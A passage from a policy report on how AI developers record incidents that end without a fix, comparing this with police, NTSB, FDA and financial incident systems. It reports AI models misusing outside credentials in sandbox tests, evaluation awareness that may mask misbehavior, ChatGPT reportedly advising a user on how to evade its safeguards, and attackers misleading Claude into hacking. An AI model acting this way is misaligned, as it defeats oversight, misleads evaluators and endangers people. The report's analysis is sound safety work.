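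The same research found a way to reduce the behavior without a new model. Anthropic tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. Yang reports that with all three measures in place, Mythos 5's rate on the narrower measure was 0.1%. That result applies only to the test scenarios, and the measures don't replace a properly built sandbox. Still, a developer may have alternatives to withdrawing a model whose fault it thinks it can't correct.

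### When a model suspects a test

Unlike an ordinary product, a model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. A low rate of misbehavior in the Mythos comparison could therefore mean that the developer corrected the fault or that the model had become better at detecting tests.

After the hacking test, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models did much less of what Mythos 5 had done, but they disagreed about the reason. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training might have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they detected that they were being evaluated.

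Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during a set of behavioral tests, and a second system scored how far this awareness had shaped a real choice. The score reached Anthropic's threshold in 43% of the test records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

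A rough calculation gives some idea of how much suspecting a test could matter. Suppose Anthropic had corrected nothing, so that Mythos 5.2 would still use outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, except that it always behaves well when it suspects a test. It would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the measured rate down to 3.1%, because 8% of 39% is about 3.1%. If it suspected a test in only 43% of scenarios, and all the measured cases came from the other 57%, its rate in those would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is worse than 3.1% but still far below 39%.

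So if the 43% is roughly right for these scenarios, the improvement is probably largely real. But the figure comes from a different set of tests, and Siren's scenarios could be easier or harder to recognize. A model can also treat a scenario as a likely test without any sign of this in its output, and methods for reading its internal activity may miss it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

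Comparing how a model behaves when it does and doesn't suspect a test would give better evidence, as would records of ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect one. If Mythos 5.2 rarely misused outside files whether or not it suspected a test, including in ordinary use, there would be a much stronger case that the problem had been corrected. Records of ordinary use take time to collect, so a developer can't have all of this evidence on the day it releases a successor.

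### What a withdrawal proves

Withdrawing a model is proof of containment if the developer can show that it has switched the model off. OpenAI could show this for the GPT-4o update because it knew which version ChatGPT users were getting. Google could show it for Gemma in AI Studio, but not for the copies people had downloaded.

To record either incident as remedied, the developer would need evidence of whom it warned or compensated, what caused the fault, and how the corrected model or its successor performed on a test that the old model failed. It should collect this evidence before dismantling the team and tools that supported the old model, especially since the EU's monitoring duty ends when a model is retired. If it stops work without this evidence, it can accurately record the case as contained and closed without remedy.

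## Does banning a user resolve a misuse case when that person cannot be reached?

Banning a user closes their account, but it doesn't help the people they have already hurt, repair the safeguard that failed, or stop them from opening another account. A developer may still have good reason to stop work on the case after a ban if the person really is out of reach and it has done everything else it can. But "out of reach" could describe a hacker protected by a foreign government, a stranger nobody identified, or someone the police could have visited if the developer had called them.

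### Who is really out of reach

In the invented log of 100 reports, the developer closed 15 cases because the actor was beyond reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case that fits this label unusually well, involving a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in the same province. Those identifications are close to what the police need for an exceptional clearance, and an American company cannot make the Chinese police arrest anyone.

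Even in this case, a developer should check that the person really cannot be reached before closing the report for that reason. Anthropic found that the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, so the local police might have had their own reasons to act.

More often the AI developer never learns who the person is. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a cluster of banned accounts that appeared to belong to a Russian-speaking developer of malicious software. Knowing the person's language does not establish their name or address, so a case like this would fail the police tests.

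In other cases the developer could reach the person through the police but decides not to report him. It may hold an email address, payment details or a record of where he logged in, any of which could help the police find him. The developer may be right not to report him, but nothing outside its control prevents it from reporting.

### How people come back after a ban

Bans can prevent a lot of harm if they come early. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to an advertising agency in France and removed the account that wrote for them. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic found had drawn little attention from real readers. The agency's customers could still hire it to do the same work with another company's model.

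The simplest way for a banned user to return is to open a new account. Anthropic says people who run covert propaganda campaigns disguise themselves with foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and services that hide their location. ThePrint reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in 2026 to collect Claude's answers, which can serve as training data for a cheaper model. Banning a few hundred of those accounts would have done little to stop the collection.

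Others use someone else's access. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, and criminals steal and resell these keys. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The developer sees only an ordinary customer when this happens. If it blocks the key, it also cuts off the business that owns the key, and the hacker can switch to another stolen one.

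A banned user can also go to another developer, which may know nothing about the ban, or download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer. Nobody can ban him from using that copy, just as Google couldn't recall downloaded copies of Gemma. The developer that banned him can no longer see what he does, although it may know more than anyone else about what he was planning. If it wants to warn anyone, the best time is when it bans him.

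### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reports that one of the lawsuits against OpenAI gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning." Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that its staff considered a referral and decided against it.

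OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. The conversations are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers interpreted them reasonably.

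After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. The company's system for catching banned users who came back, including people banned over violence, had missed her, so the ban had not even contained the misuse.

The B.C. government told 1130 NewsRadio that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a previously scheduled meeting, and did not mention its concerns about the attacker's conversations. It is unclear whether the OpenAI staff at the meeting knew about the account by then.

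More seriously, the American magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. The journalist behind the report said in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that he was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. If the report is right, the model itself had a fault. Calling the police in June 2025 might have stopped the attacker, but it would have left that fault in place for other users.

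No source shows how OpenAI recorded the case in 2025, but it could easily have looked finished in a log. Nobody had been hurt yet, so there was no injury to repair, and a developer that saw the user as the cause could have treated the ban as the correction. It might then have listed the case as remedied without checking whether she had come back.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for police referrals, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, point users in distress to local support, and get better at detecting banned users who return. It would also periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

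OpenAI had changed some of its referral criteria before the letter. It had brought in experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement several months earlier, and it no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

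If OpenAI was already using the looser criteria before February, it could have applied them to people it had banned under the stricter ones, and might have found this account in time. O'Leary did not say when the criteria changed or mention any such recheck. Whenever a developer changes its criteria, it has good reason to reopen the cases it closed under the old ones, at least those that involved a threat to someone's life.

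The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation in which a user expressed an intention to hurt others, and to direct the user to human support, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, Canada's national police, about someone who may kill or seriously harm another person. Services would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

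These would be guidelines, which may be weaker than a legal duty to report. British Columbia welcomed the bill but thought it fell short, and in September its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). As of December 5, the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year (howardalaw, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Ten months after the shooting, the main changes were those OpenAI itself had made or promised.

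### The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

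Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as it found them, but did not publish how many there were. It also notified affected organizations "as appropriate," coordinated with the authorities and informed industry partners. It did not name the affected organizations, perhaps because a victim may not want it known that spies got into its network. As a result, readers can't tell whether every targeted organization received a warning.

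The company then expanded its detection systems and improved its classifiers, the automated filters that look for signs of hacking. It was also prototyping tools to detect such attacks earlier and developing new ways to investigate large ones. Fortune (2025) covered the bans, notifications and new classifiers, relying on Anthropic's account.

Two safeguards failed in this case. Claude agreed to do the work because the operators misled it about their purpose, and Anthropic's monitoring did not catch them until the attack had been going on for some time. Most of the changes Anthropic listed address the monitoring failure. Better monitoring may be the more practical correction, since a model often can't verify a user's claims about himself. But Anthropic published no test of whether the new classifiers would have caught the same group sooner, so the disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic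 contained the attack but weaker evidence that it remedied the failures.

The attribution also falls short of the police standard, because Anthropic named a state sponsor but no individual. Anthropic could not have reached these people even if it had named them. The lack of a named individual matters more to outsiders, who cannot check a claim that a foreign state was responsible. Companies might also make that claim more often if it became an accepted reason to close a case.

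Ten months later, Anthropic reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to individuals, partly through free software that reproduces much of it. So even if this group never came back, banning it did little to stop others from using the method. Encouragingly, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it, and traced all the cases in that part of its report to other Claude models. The safeguards may be the reason, though hackers may also have preferred models that were cheaper or easier to get.

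### How often do banned users return?

Developers publish many reports of bans but apparently no figure for how often the people they ban return. OpenAI (2025) counted over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study.

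The number of banned accounts can rise because bans are failing. A developer that bans 1,000 accounts may have banned 1,000 people, or the same 200 people five times each.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banned accounts in a China-linked cluster that asked ChatGPT for comments insulting a Chinese dissident, Li Ying. OpenAI's previous report had described similar harassment of Li by someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The people may have been different, so this doesn't prove that anyone returned, but the campaign against Li evidently continued. This time ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, a safeguard that helps no matter who makes the request.

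Some banned users may also return unnoticed because developers add new monitoring after only some bans. Anthropic added it after banning the hackers in Changsha, to catch related activity, but its account of the case does not include the number of people it caught that way.

A developer could estimate a return rate from its own records by dividing the number of banned users it later caught on another account by the total number it had banned. The estimate would be too low because it would leave out users who returned without being caught. Until February 2026, for example, the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have been counted as not having returned.

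Tips from outside can help correct for this. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people and later catches 150 of them on new accounts, a return rate of 15%. Separately, the police and other companies tell it about 20 of the 1,000 who have come back, and the developer had already caught 15 of those. Its system seems to catch about three-quarters of returning users, which suggests that about 200 people returned (150 ÷ 0.75), or 20%. The true figure is probably higher, since outsiders are likely to notice the careless users, who are also the easiest for the developer to catch. The estimate also leaves out people who moved to another company's model.

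### What a developer can still do

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps for its investigators: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. After banning the accounts ("disrupt"), they improve safeguards ("strengthen") and share information with governments, other investigators and the public ("share"). Warning victims is not a separate step, although Anthropic's reports show that it has warned some.

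A misuse case can have too many victims for the AI developer to warn directly. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Each customer may hold data about thousands of people. The developer can tell the software company, and perhaps the 200 customers, but will have to rely on them to tell everyone else.

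Referring the case to the authorities makes sense even when an arrest is unlikely. The police may connect the case with others, and the suspect may travel to a country whose police will arrest him. If the developer never identified him, the police can demand phone and bank records that the developer has no right to see.

Sharing warning signs with other developers addresses the case where a banned user moves to another company's service. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) reports that a lead from Meta allowed OpenAI to ban accounts producing divisive posts about American politics. Technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers use, reveal little about ordinary people. It is riskier to share a list of people suspected of violence, because someone banned by mistake could lose access to every major chatbot and have nobody to appeal to.

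Correcting the safeguard needs no help from the user at all. The table compares what the two companies disclosed about each step.

| Step | OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | Anthropic, 2025 hacking campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Warn victims | No warning reported before the attack | Notified affected organizations "as appropriate" |
| Tell the authorities | After the shooting | During the ten-day investigation |
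| Share warning signs | Promised to work with other companies on best practices | Notified industry partners and published a report |
| Correct the safeguard | Loosened its referral criteria and promised better detection of returning users | Improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection |
| Show that the correction works | No test results in the letter | No test results in the disclosure |

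Anthropic's decision was easier because it had evidence of crimes in progress against organizations that would want to know, while OpenAI's user had written about violence but, as far as OpenAI knew, had not hurt anyone.

### Should developers report more users to the police?

After the shooting, B.C. Premier David Eby said OpenAI appeared to have had the opportunity to prevent it. He supported a single national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thought Canada should consider a reporting rule but warned that it would be "really hard to write" without side effects (The Canadian Press, 2026).

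The main difficulty is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. That still produces about 10,000 false alarms, so if every flag went to the police, less than 1% of the reports would concern someone planning an attack.

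Human reviewers improve this a great deal. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen to the same flags under two thresholds. Under the strict one, reviewers refer 80% of the real attackers and 1% of the false alarms. Under the looser one, they refer 90% of the real attackers and 5% of the false alarms.

| | Real attackers reported | Other people reported | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
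| Every flag goes to the police | 90 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Loose threshold | 81 | 500 | 19 |
| Strict threshold | 72 | 100 | 28 |

The loose threshold finds nine more attackers than the strict one, but it also reports 400 more people who were not planning anything. Many would accept that trade, since one attacker can kill several people. But a police visit can be frightening, and sometimes dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. The police would also have to investigate 581 reports instead of 172, and could miss a real attacker among them.

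Wider reporting could also stop people from confiding in a chatbot. Someone who fears a visit from the police may keep his violent thoughts to himself, and then the chatbot can't direct him to help. Wider reporting also raises privacy concerns for other users. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) opposes using Canada's planned online harms law to make AI companies report more of what people write in private chats. *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Canadian civil-liberties group JCCF, opposes state involvement more broadly.

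One reply is that much of the intrusion on privacy has already happened by the time a developer considers referring a user to the police. OpenAI's system had scanned the attacker's conversations and its staff had reviewed the case. Not telling the police protected her from an investigation, but not from having her conversations read. The reply is fair for users whom a developer has already banned over violence, but it is a poor argument for scanning more conversations or for reporting people whose cases no human has reviewed.

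Supporters of regulation also object to leaving the threshold to each company. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) uses the Tumbler Ridge case to argue for bringing chatbots under the law immediately, and notes that OpenAI's leadership had applied an internal threshold. A public threshold would at least let people know when a company might report them. The Logic (2026) surveyed its own subscribers and found that 77% supported mandatory reporting of suspected imminent violence, although nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. Subscribers to a business news site are not a representative sample of Canadians.

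OpenAI's old threshold required an imminent risk, and its reviewers decided that the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet it. A law with the same requirement could have produced the same decision. A looser law might have led to a referral, though nobody can know whether the police could have prevented the attack eight months later.

Whatever its threshold for calling the police, a developer could record, for each user it bans over violence, who decided against calling them and why. A reviewer could then reopen the case if the criteria changed or the user came back. Keeping this record would not send any more private conversations to the police.

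## How do other fields record cases that end without a fix?

The headline police figure in England and Wales once had some of the same faults as the American clearance rate. Until April 2013, official statistics concentrated on "detections," meaning crimes the police had resolved with a charge, a caution or a similar step. According to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, only about 30% of crimes received an outcome under that system. The figures did not show how the rest had ended. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales* explains that local detection targets also gave police forces a reason to pursue particular crimes to improve their numbers.

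Since April 2014, forces have had to give every recorded crime an outcome, including crimes they failed to solve.

### The police outcome codes

The Home Office's *Outcomes for Recorded Crimes* (2026) lists the current codes, which begin with a charge and run up to 24. The table shows those closest to exceptional clearance and to ordinary failure.

| Code | Outcome | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
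| 5 | The offender has died | Enough evidence to have charged him, plus the date and circumstances of the death and the source of that information |
| 12 | The suspect is too ill to prosecute, or died before the police had enough evidence to charge | Information that the named suspect was responsible, and that he is ill or dead |
| 14 | No named suspect, and the victim is not able to support police action | That the victim was not able to support efforts to identify the offender |
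| 15 | Named suspect and a supportive victim, but evidential difficulties | What the difficulties are |
| 16 | Named suspect, but the victim is not able to support police action | That the victim was not able to support action |
| 18 | No suspect identified | That the police investigated as far as reasonably possible |

The FBI has one reason code for an offender's death, while this list has two, and the choice between them depends on how strong the evidence was when the offender died. Code 16 is also stricter than American practice has often been, because officers may not use it when they cannot contact the victim or the victim does not reply. The Baltimore County detective who closed a case after several unanswered calls to the girl's mother could not have used code 16 on that basis.

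Most of the Los Angeles sheriff's faulty clearances would have needed less favorable labels here. Cases without an identified suspect would generally fall under code 18, and cases with a named suspect whom detectives could not locate would fall under code 15 if the victim supported action. Under both codes, the police can stop active work without suggesting that they solved the crime. If they later reopen a code 18 case and identify a suspect, they must change the code.

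The force that investigated the crime normally assigns the outcome, but some decisions need someone more senior or more independent. For example, the force needs approval from an inspector, an equivalent member of staff or an independent decision-making team to close a rape or high-risk domestic abuse case under code 15.

The rules are stricter for cancelling a recorded crime, which is the closest equivalent to the American "unfounded." To cancel a crime because it never happened, police need new, verifiable information, and the person who decides must be independent of the investigation. The Home Office gives the example of a man found with a serious head wound. Police record an assault, but security footage shows that he fell, so they can cancel it. For rape and homicide, the decision usually belongs to the force crime registrar, a specialist who oversees the force's crime records. If a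 victim withdraws a report, that isn't enough to cancel the crime when there is clear concern that someone pressured the victim.

### What the figures revealed

The Home Office's *Crime Outcomes in England and Wales 2014/15* (2015) was the first bulletin based entirely on the new system. Police had closed 49% of that year's crimes without identifying a suspect, including 70% of thefts. Of all closures without a suspect, 32% happened on the day police recorded the crime, and almost all of these were for theft, criminal damage or arson. A same-day closure can be reasonable if a bicycle has disappeared and there is no witness or camera, but the public could now see how often police closed cases this quickly.

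The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures, which cover about 4.4 million crimes against people, businesses and other organizations. By the end of the year, 7.3% had led to a charge or a court summons. Police had closed 40.9% without identifying a suspect and 39.0% because of evidential difficulties, including cases where the victim did not support action. Another 6.9% were still under investigation.

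The Home Office follows the crimes recorded in a given year and updates their outcomes as investigations end. Of the rapes recorded in the year to March 2025, 2.8% had led to a charge when the figures were first published, and 5.2% had a year later. The share closed because of evidential difficulties rose from 47.5% to 68.4% over the same period. This method avoids clearance rates above 100% and shows that first-year figures can be a poor guide to the outcomes of slow cases.

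Better outcome codes did not by themselves improve investigations. The share of these crimes that led to a charge fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, then recovered somewhat. Many things affect charge rates, so the fall doesn't show that the codes did harm, but the numbers were available to anyone who wanted to question the police about it.

### How the codes fail in practice

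A precise code is useful only if officers apply it correctly. The Greater London Authority's *London victim attrition review* describes an audit in which the Metropolitan Police checked its use of code 16 in 334 records and found it correct in only 97 (29%). These errors are serious because they attribute the end of a case to the victim when the real reason may be something the police did or didn't do. The audit covered only one force, so the national error rate could be quite different.

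The police may also stop investigating too early even when the code is accurate. Inspectors examined 78 domestic abuse cases and found 15 in which investigators had missed reasonable lines of inquiry before closing the case, according to Police Professional's *Police reluctant to pursue evidence-led domestic abuse cases, report finds*. Many of the cases that police had closed themselves had no record that anyone had checked the decision.

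His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, found something similar across the country. Its 2023 report, *Police performance*, described supervisors agreeing to close investigations that still had open lines of inquiry. There was little sign of improvement by September 2026, when Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* reported that none of the 13 forces inspected so far under a new program had earned a "good" rating for investigating crime.

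Combined figures have also returned. *Safer and Stronger Communities*, a performance update on policing in Greater Manchester, groups outcomes 1 to 8 as "positive outcomes" or the "solved rate," which rose from 13.0% to 16.9% in the year to December 2025. That range includes code 5, so the rate appears to count some cases in which the offender died, as well as charges. Such cases are few and probably have little effect on the total. But a police force can evidently have a detailed list of outcomes and still combine several into a figure that sounds like success. In July 2026 the Home Office began consulting users about bringing its own headline measures closer to those the police use to judge their performance.

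Outside inspection has the best record of improving the data. Since 2014, HMICFRS has regularly checked whether forces record the crimes people report to them. It estimated that they recorded 80.5% in 2014 and 92.4% by the end of its 2021–22 inspections. *What we found*, a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, calls these audits a key driver of the improvement, and all nine forces the regulator interviewed agreed. Several forces had separated the staff who record crimes from those who monitor performance, which leaves less room for manipulation.

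These percentages measure whether police record crimes at all, not whether they choose the right outcome. The gains can also fade between inspections, which happen every three to five years. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but only 85.6% at its next inspection in the 2021–22 program. Inspections can have side effects too. One force that received a poor grade began "recording everything" and later had to cancel the records of crimes it had disproved.

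### Transport safety recommendations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other transport accidents. It recommends changes to regulators, companies and other organizations, and although it cannot force them to make those changes, it can decide how to classify their responses.

The board gives each recommendation a status. These are some of the main ones:

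| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked, or has begun |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is not making adequate progress, but the board still hopes to persuade it |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the aim in another way |
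| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has not done it, and the board sees no point in further discussion |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that the recommendation was unnecessary or mistaken |

The recipient of a recommendation writes to the board to explain what it has done, and the board decides whether this is enough. Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply to a recommendation and requires reasons for any refusal. A public database lists the recommendations and their statuses, including which ones an agency rejected.

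"Closed, unacceptable action" is very close to "closed without remedy." It lets the board stop spending time on a hopeless case without making it look like a success, and the organization that refused to act doesn't choose the wording. The board also applies the status to each recommendation rather than to the whole accident. If an airline retrains its pilots but a manufacturer refuses to redesign a faulty valve, the board can record one success and one failure.

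The board has long reported that recipients act on roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for an agency that can't compel anyone, but the board may avoid recommending things that nobody will do, and an action it accepts won't necessarily prevent the next accident.

Some safety recommendations take decades to carry out. After two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969 and killed four people, the National Transportation Safety Board began calling for technology that could stop a train automatically if its crew made a mistake. In 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required this technology, called positive train control, on many rail lines. Railroads finished installing it in December 2020. By the board's count, it could have prevented accidents that killed more than 300 people over those five decades. The board's public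 record kept the issue from being forgotten, but railroads did not fully install the system until Congress required it.

### Ending a product recall

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes a company's recall of a dangerous food, drug or medical device as "completed" when the company has recovered all the product it could reasonably expect to recover, or has finished correcting it. The FDA classes the recall as "terminated" only when it agrees that the company has done enough.

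Section 7.55 of the FDA's regulations sets two conditions for ending a recall. The company must have made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product under its recall plan, and it must be reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected to a degree that matches the danger.

A company that wants the FDA to end a recall must send its latest status report and explain what happened to the product. The report covers how many customers the company notified, how many replied, how much product they returned or corrected, and the results of "effectiveness checks," in which someone contacts customers to confirm they received the warning and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the checks may cover all customers, a sample of them, or none.

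Suppose a company sold 10,000 infusion pumps and has repaired 9,400. Of the other 600, hospitals have thrown away 450, and nobody can find the last 150. The FDA could end the recall if the company had made "reasonable efforts" to find them and the remaining danger was small. That phrase allows for what a company cannot do, like "if possible" in the EU's AI code. But in a recall, the company must account for all 10,000 pumps, and the regulator decides whether it is acceptable to leave 150 unfound.

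The test has been hard to apply consistently. In a 2011 report on medical device recalls, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies in many high-risk recalls could not correct or remove every device, often because they could not find the devices or their users. The FDA had no clear criteria for judging whether a company had done enough, and it often missed its own deadlines for deciding whether to end a recall. The FDA's public recall database usually shows how many devices were on the market and whether the recall has ended, but not how many the company recovered, so readers can't tell a nearly complete recall from one that the FDA ended with many devices missing.

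A correction can also be faulty. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale the particles. It repaired some of its Trilogy ventilators with a new foam, then recalled a number of those in 2022 because the new foam could come loose and block the flow of air. Some repaired machines still contained traces of the old foam. A count of repaired ventilators would have included these as successes.

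The FDA's test also concerns only the product. People the product has already injured generally have to seek compensation from the company or in court, so the FDA can terminate a recall before they have received any remedy.

### Restored services and corrected causes in finance

A bank can often get a failed payment service running again before anyone knows why it failed. Finance is therefore a useful field for checking whether regulators distinguish containing an incident from correcting its cause.

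Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisors in three stages. The standard form has separate fields for when the firm restored its services, when it addressed the root cause and when it resolved the incident. A supervisor can therefore see, for example, that a payment service was back on Monday but that the firm did not correct the fault until three weeks later.

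Under DORA, the final report is due when the firm finishes analyzing the root cause, even if its fix is not yet in place. This gets the explanation to the supervisor sooner, but the last required report can arrive before anyone knows whether the fix works. The firm supplies the dates, although its supervisor can question them. DORA also requires the EU's financial supervisory authorities to report each year, in anonymous and combined form, on the number of major incidents and firms' remedial actions.

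British rules separate the two steps less clearly. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2026) covers clearing houses, securities depositories and payment systems. The Bank expects a first report within 24 hours after a firm decides that an incident is serious enough to report. The firm must send updates when something important changes, including when it resolves the incident, and a final report within 30 working days of resolving it.

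The Bank allows more time for the final report if, for example, an incident is so complex that the firm doesn't yet know the root cause. So a firm can call an incident resolved before it has found the cause, let alone corrected it. The Bank's guidance doesn't define "resolved" or provide a separate status for an incident whose cause the firm has corrected. It also gives the final deadline as 60 working days after resolution in one paragraph and 60 days in another.

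It makes some sense for payment system rules to focus on restoring service, because an outage can leave people unable to pay for things. The Bank will still normally receive an explanation of the cause later. But a count of resolved incidents would combine permanent repairs with systems that were merely running again. The rules don't take effect until March 18, 2027, so there are no results to judge them by.

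### What would work for AI

The table compares the systems on three features.

| System | Separate labels for unfixed cases | Who decides | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police outcomes, England and Wales | Yes | The police force, with outside inspection | Yes, by outcome |
| NTSB recommendations | Yes | The NTSB, not the organization that has to act | Yes, and the status of each recommendation |
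| FDA recalls | No, a terminated recall may leave some product unrecovered | The FDA | The status of each recall, but usually not the amount recovered |
| DORA | Separate dates for restored service and corrected cause | The firm, though its supervisor can question it | Yearly combined reports |
| Bank of England, from 2027 | No | The firm | None described in the guidance |

Separate labels would be the easiest feature for AI developers to adopt. They require no new technology or agency, and a developer already knows whether it has stopped a harm, found the cause or run out of options. DORA's separate dates suit AI especially well because developers often respond first by restoring an earlier version of a model. But the Metropolitan Police audit shows that even detailed labels can be wrong most of the time when the people closing the cases choose them and nobody checks.

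An outside decision maker is harder to copy for AI incidents. The NTSB can reject a company's answer with some authority because its own experts have usually investigated the accident and examined the wreckage. Few outsiders have comparable access to an AI incident, and Wei and Heim describe incident investigation in AI as still immature. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI could not run the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An AI regulator without comparable access would have to judge the developer's answer mainly from the developer's evidence.

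The NTSB can consider every response individually, but nobody could do that for 4.4 million crimes or for every bad answer from a popular chatbot. Police inspectors check a sample, which would probably suit AI logs better. Sampling requires access to the files and a clear rule for what a correct entry looks like. It is also slow, as Sussex shows, and AI models may change several times between inspections.

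Publishing counts of closed cases would only partly carry over to AI. A developer could easily publish how many cases it had closed under each label, but the totals would mean little while AI lacks agreed rules for what counts as one case. The police have such rules but struggle to keep them stable. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that a 2023 change to how police count several crimes in one incident prevents direct comparison of later inspection results with earlier ones.

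Having several groups who can notice the same event also helps. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff and others also contributed, sometimes adding new details about a collision that someone else had reported. A private conversation with a chatbot may have no witness except the user, who may not realize that the answer was wrong.

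The FDA's test depends most on conditions that AI often lacks. A manufacturer knows how many pumps it made, each has a serial number, and a repaired pump stays repaired unless the repair was faulty. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer could come close to these conditions by listing every customer with access and confirming that each had moved to the corrected version. But it can't trace every copy of downloaded weights or every wrong answer that people have saved or forwarded, so neither the developer nor a regulator could know what share of them a recall had reached.

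## What should a rule require before an AI incident can be closed?

A rule for closing AI incidents has to allow for harm that nobody can repair. It can still require the developer to prove that the harm is beyond repair, and to count such cases separately from remedied ones. The table outlines such a rule. Some parts come from published proposals for AI or from practice in other fields. The rest is inference, mostly from the police record, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI incidents.

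| Part of the rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| First, follow-up and final reports under one case number | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Separate statuses for remedied, closed without remedy and dismissed | Inference from the police outcome codes in England and Wales |
| Written evidence on four tests, with a reason code | Inference from the FBI's rules and Austin's four-question form |
| A list of the steps still possible, with proof that the developer took them | Inference from the way the NTSB tracks each recommendation separately |
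| Approval from outside the team responsible | Inference from English police practice |
| A regulator that can refuse | Inference from FDA recalls and the NTSB |
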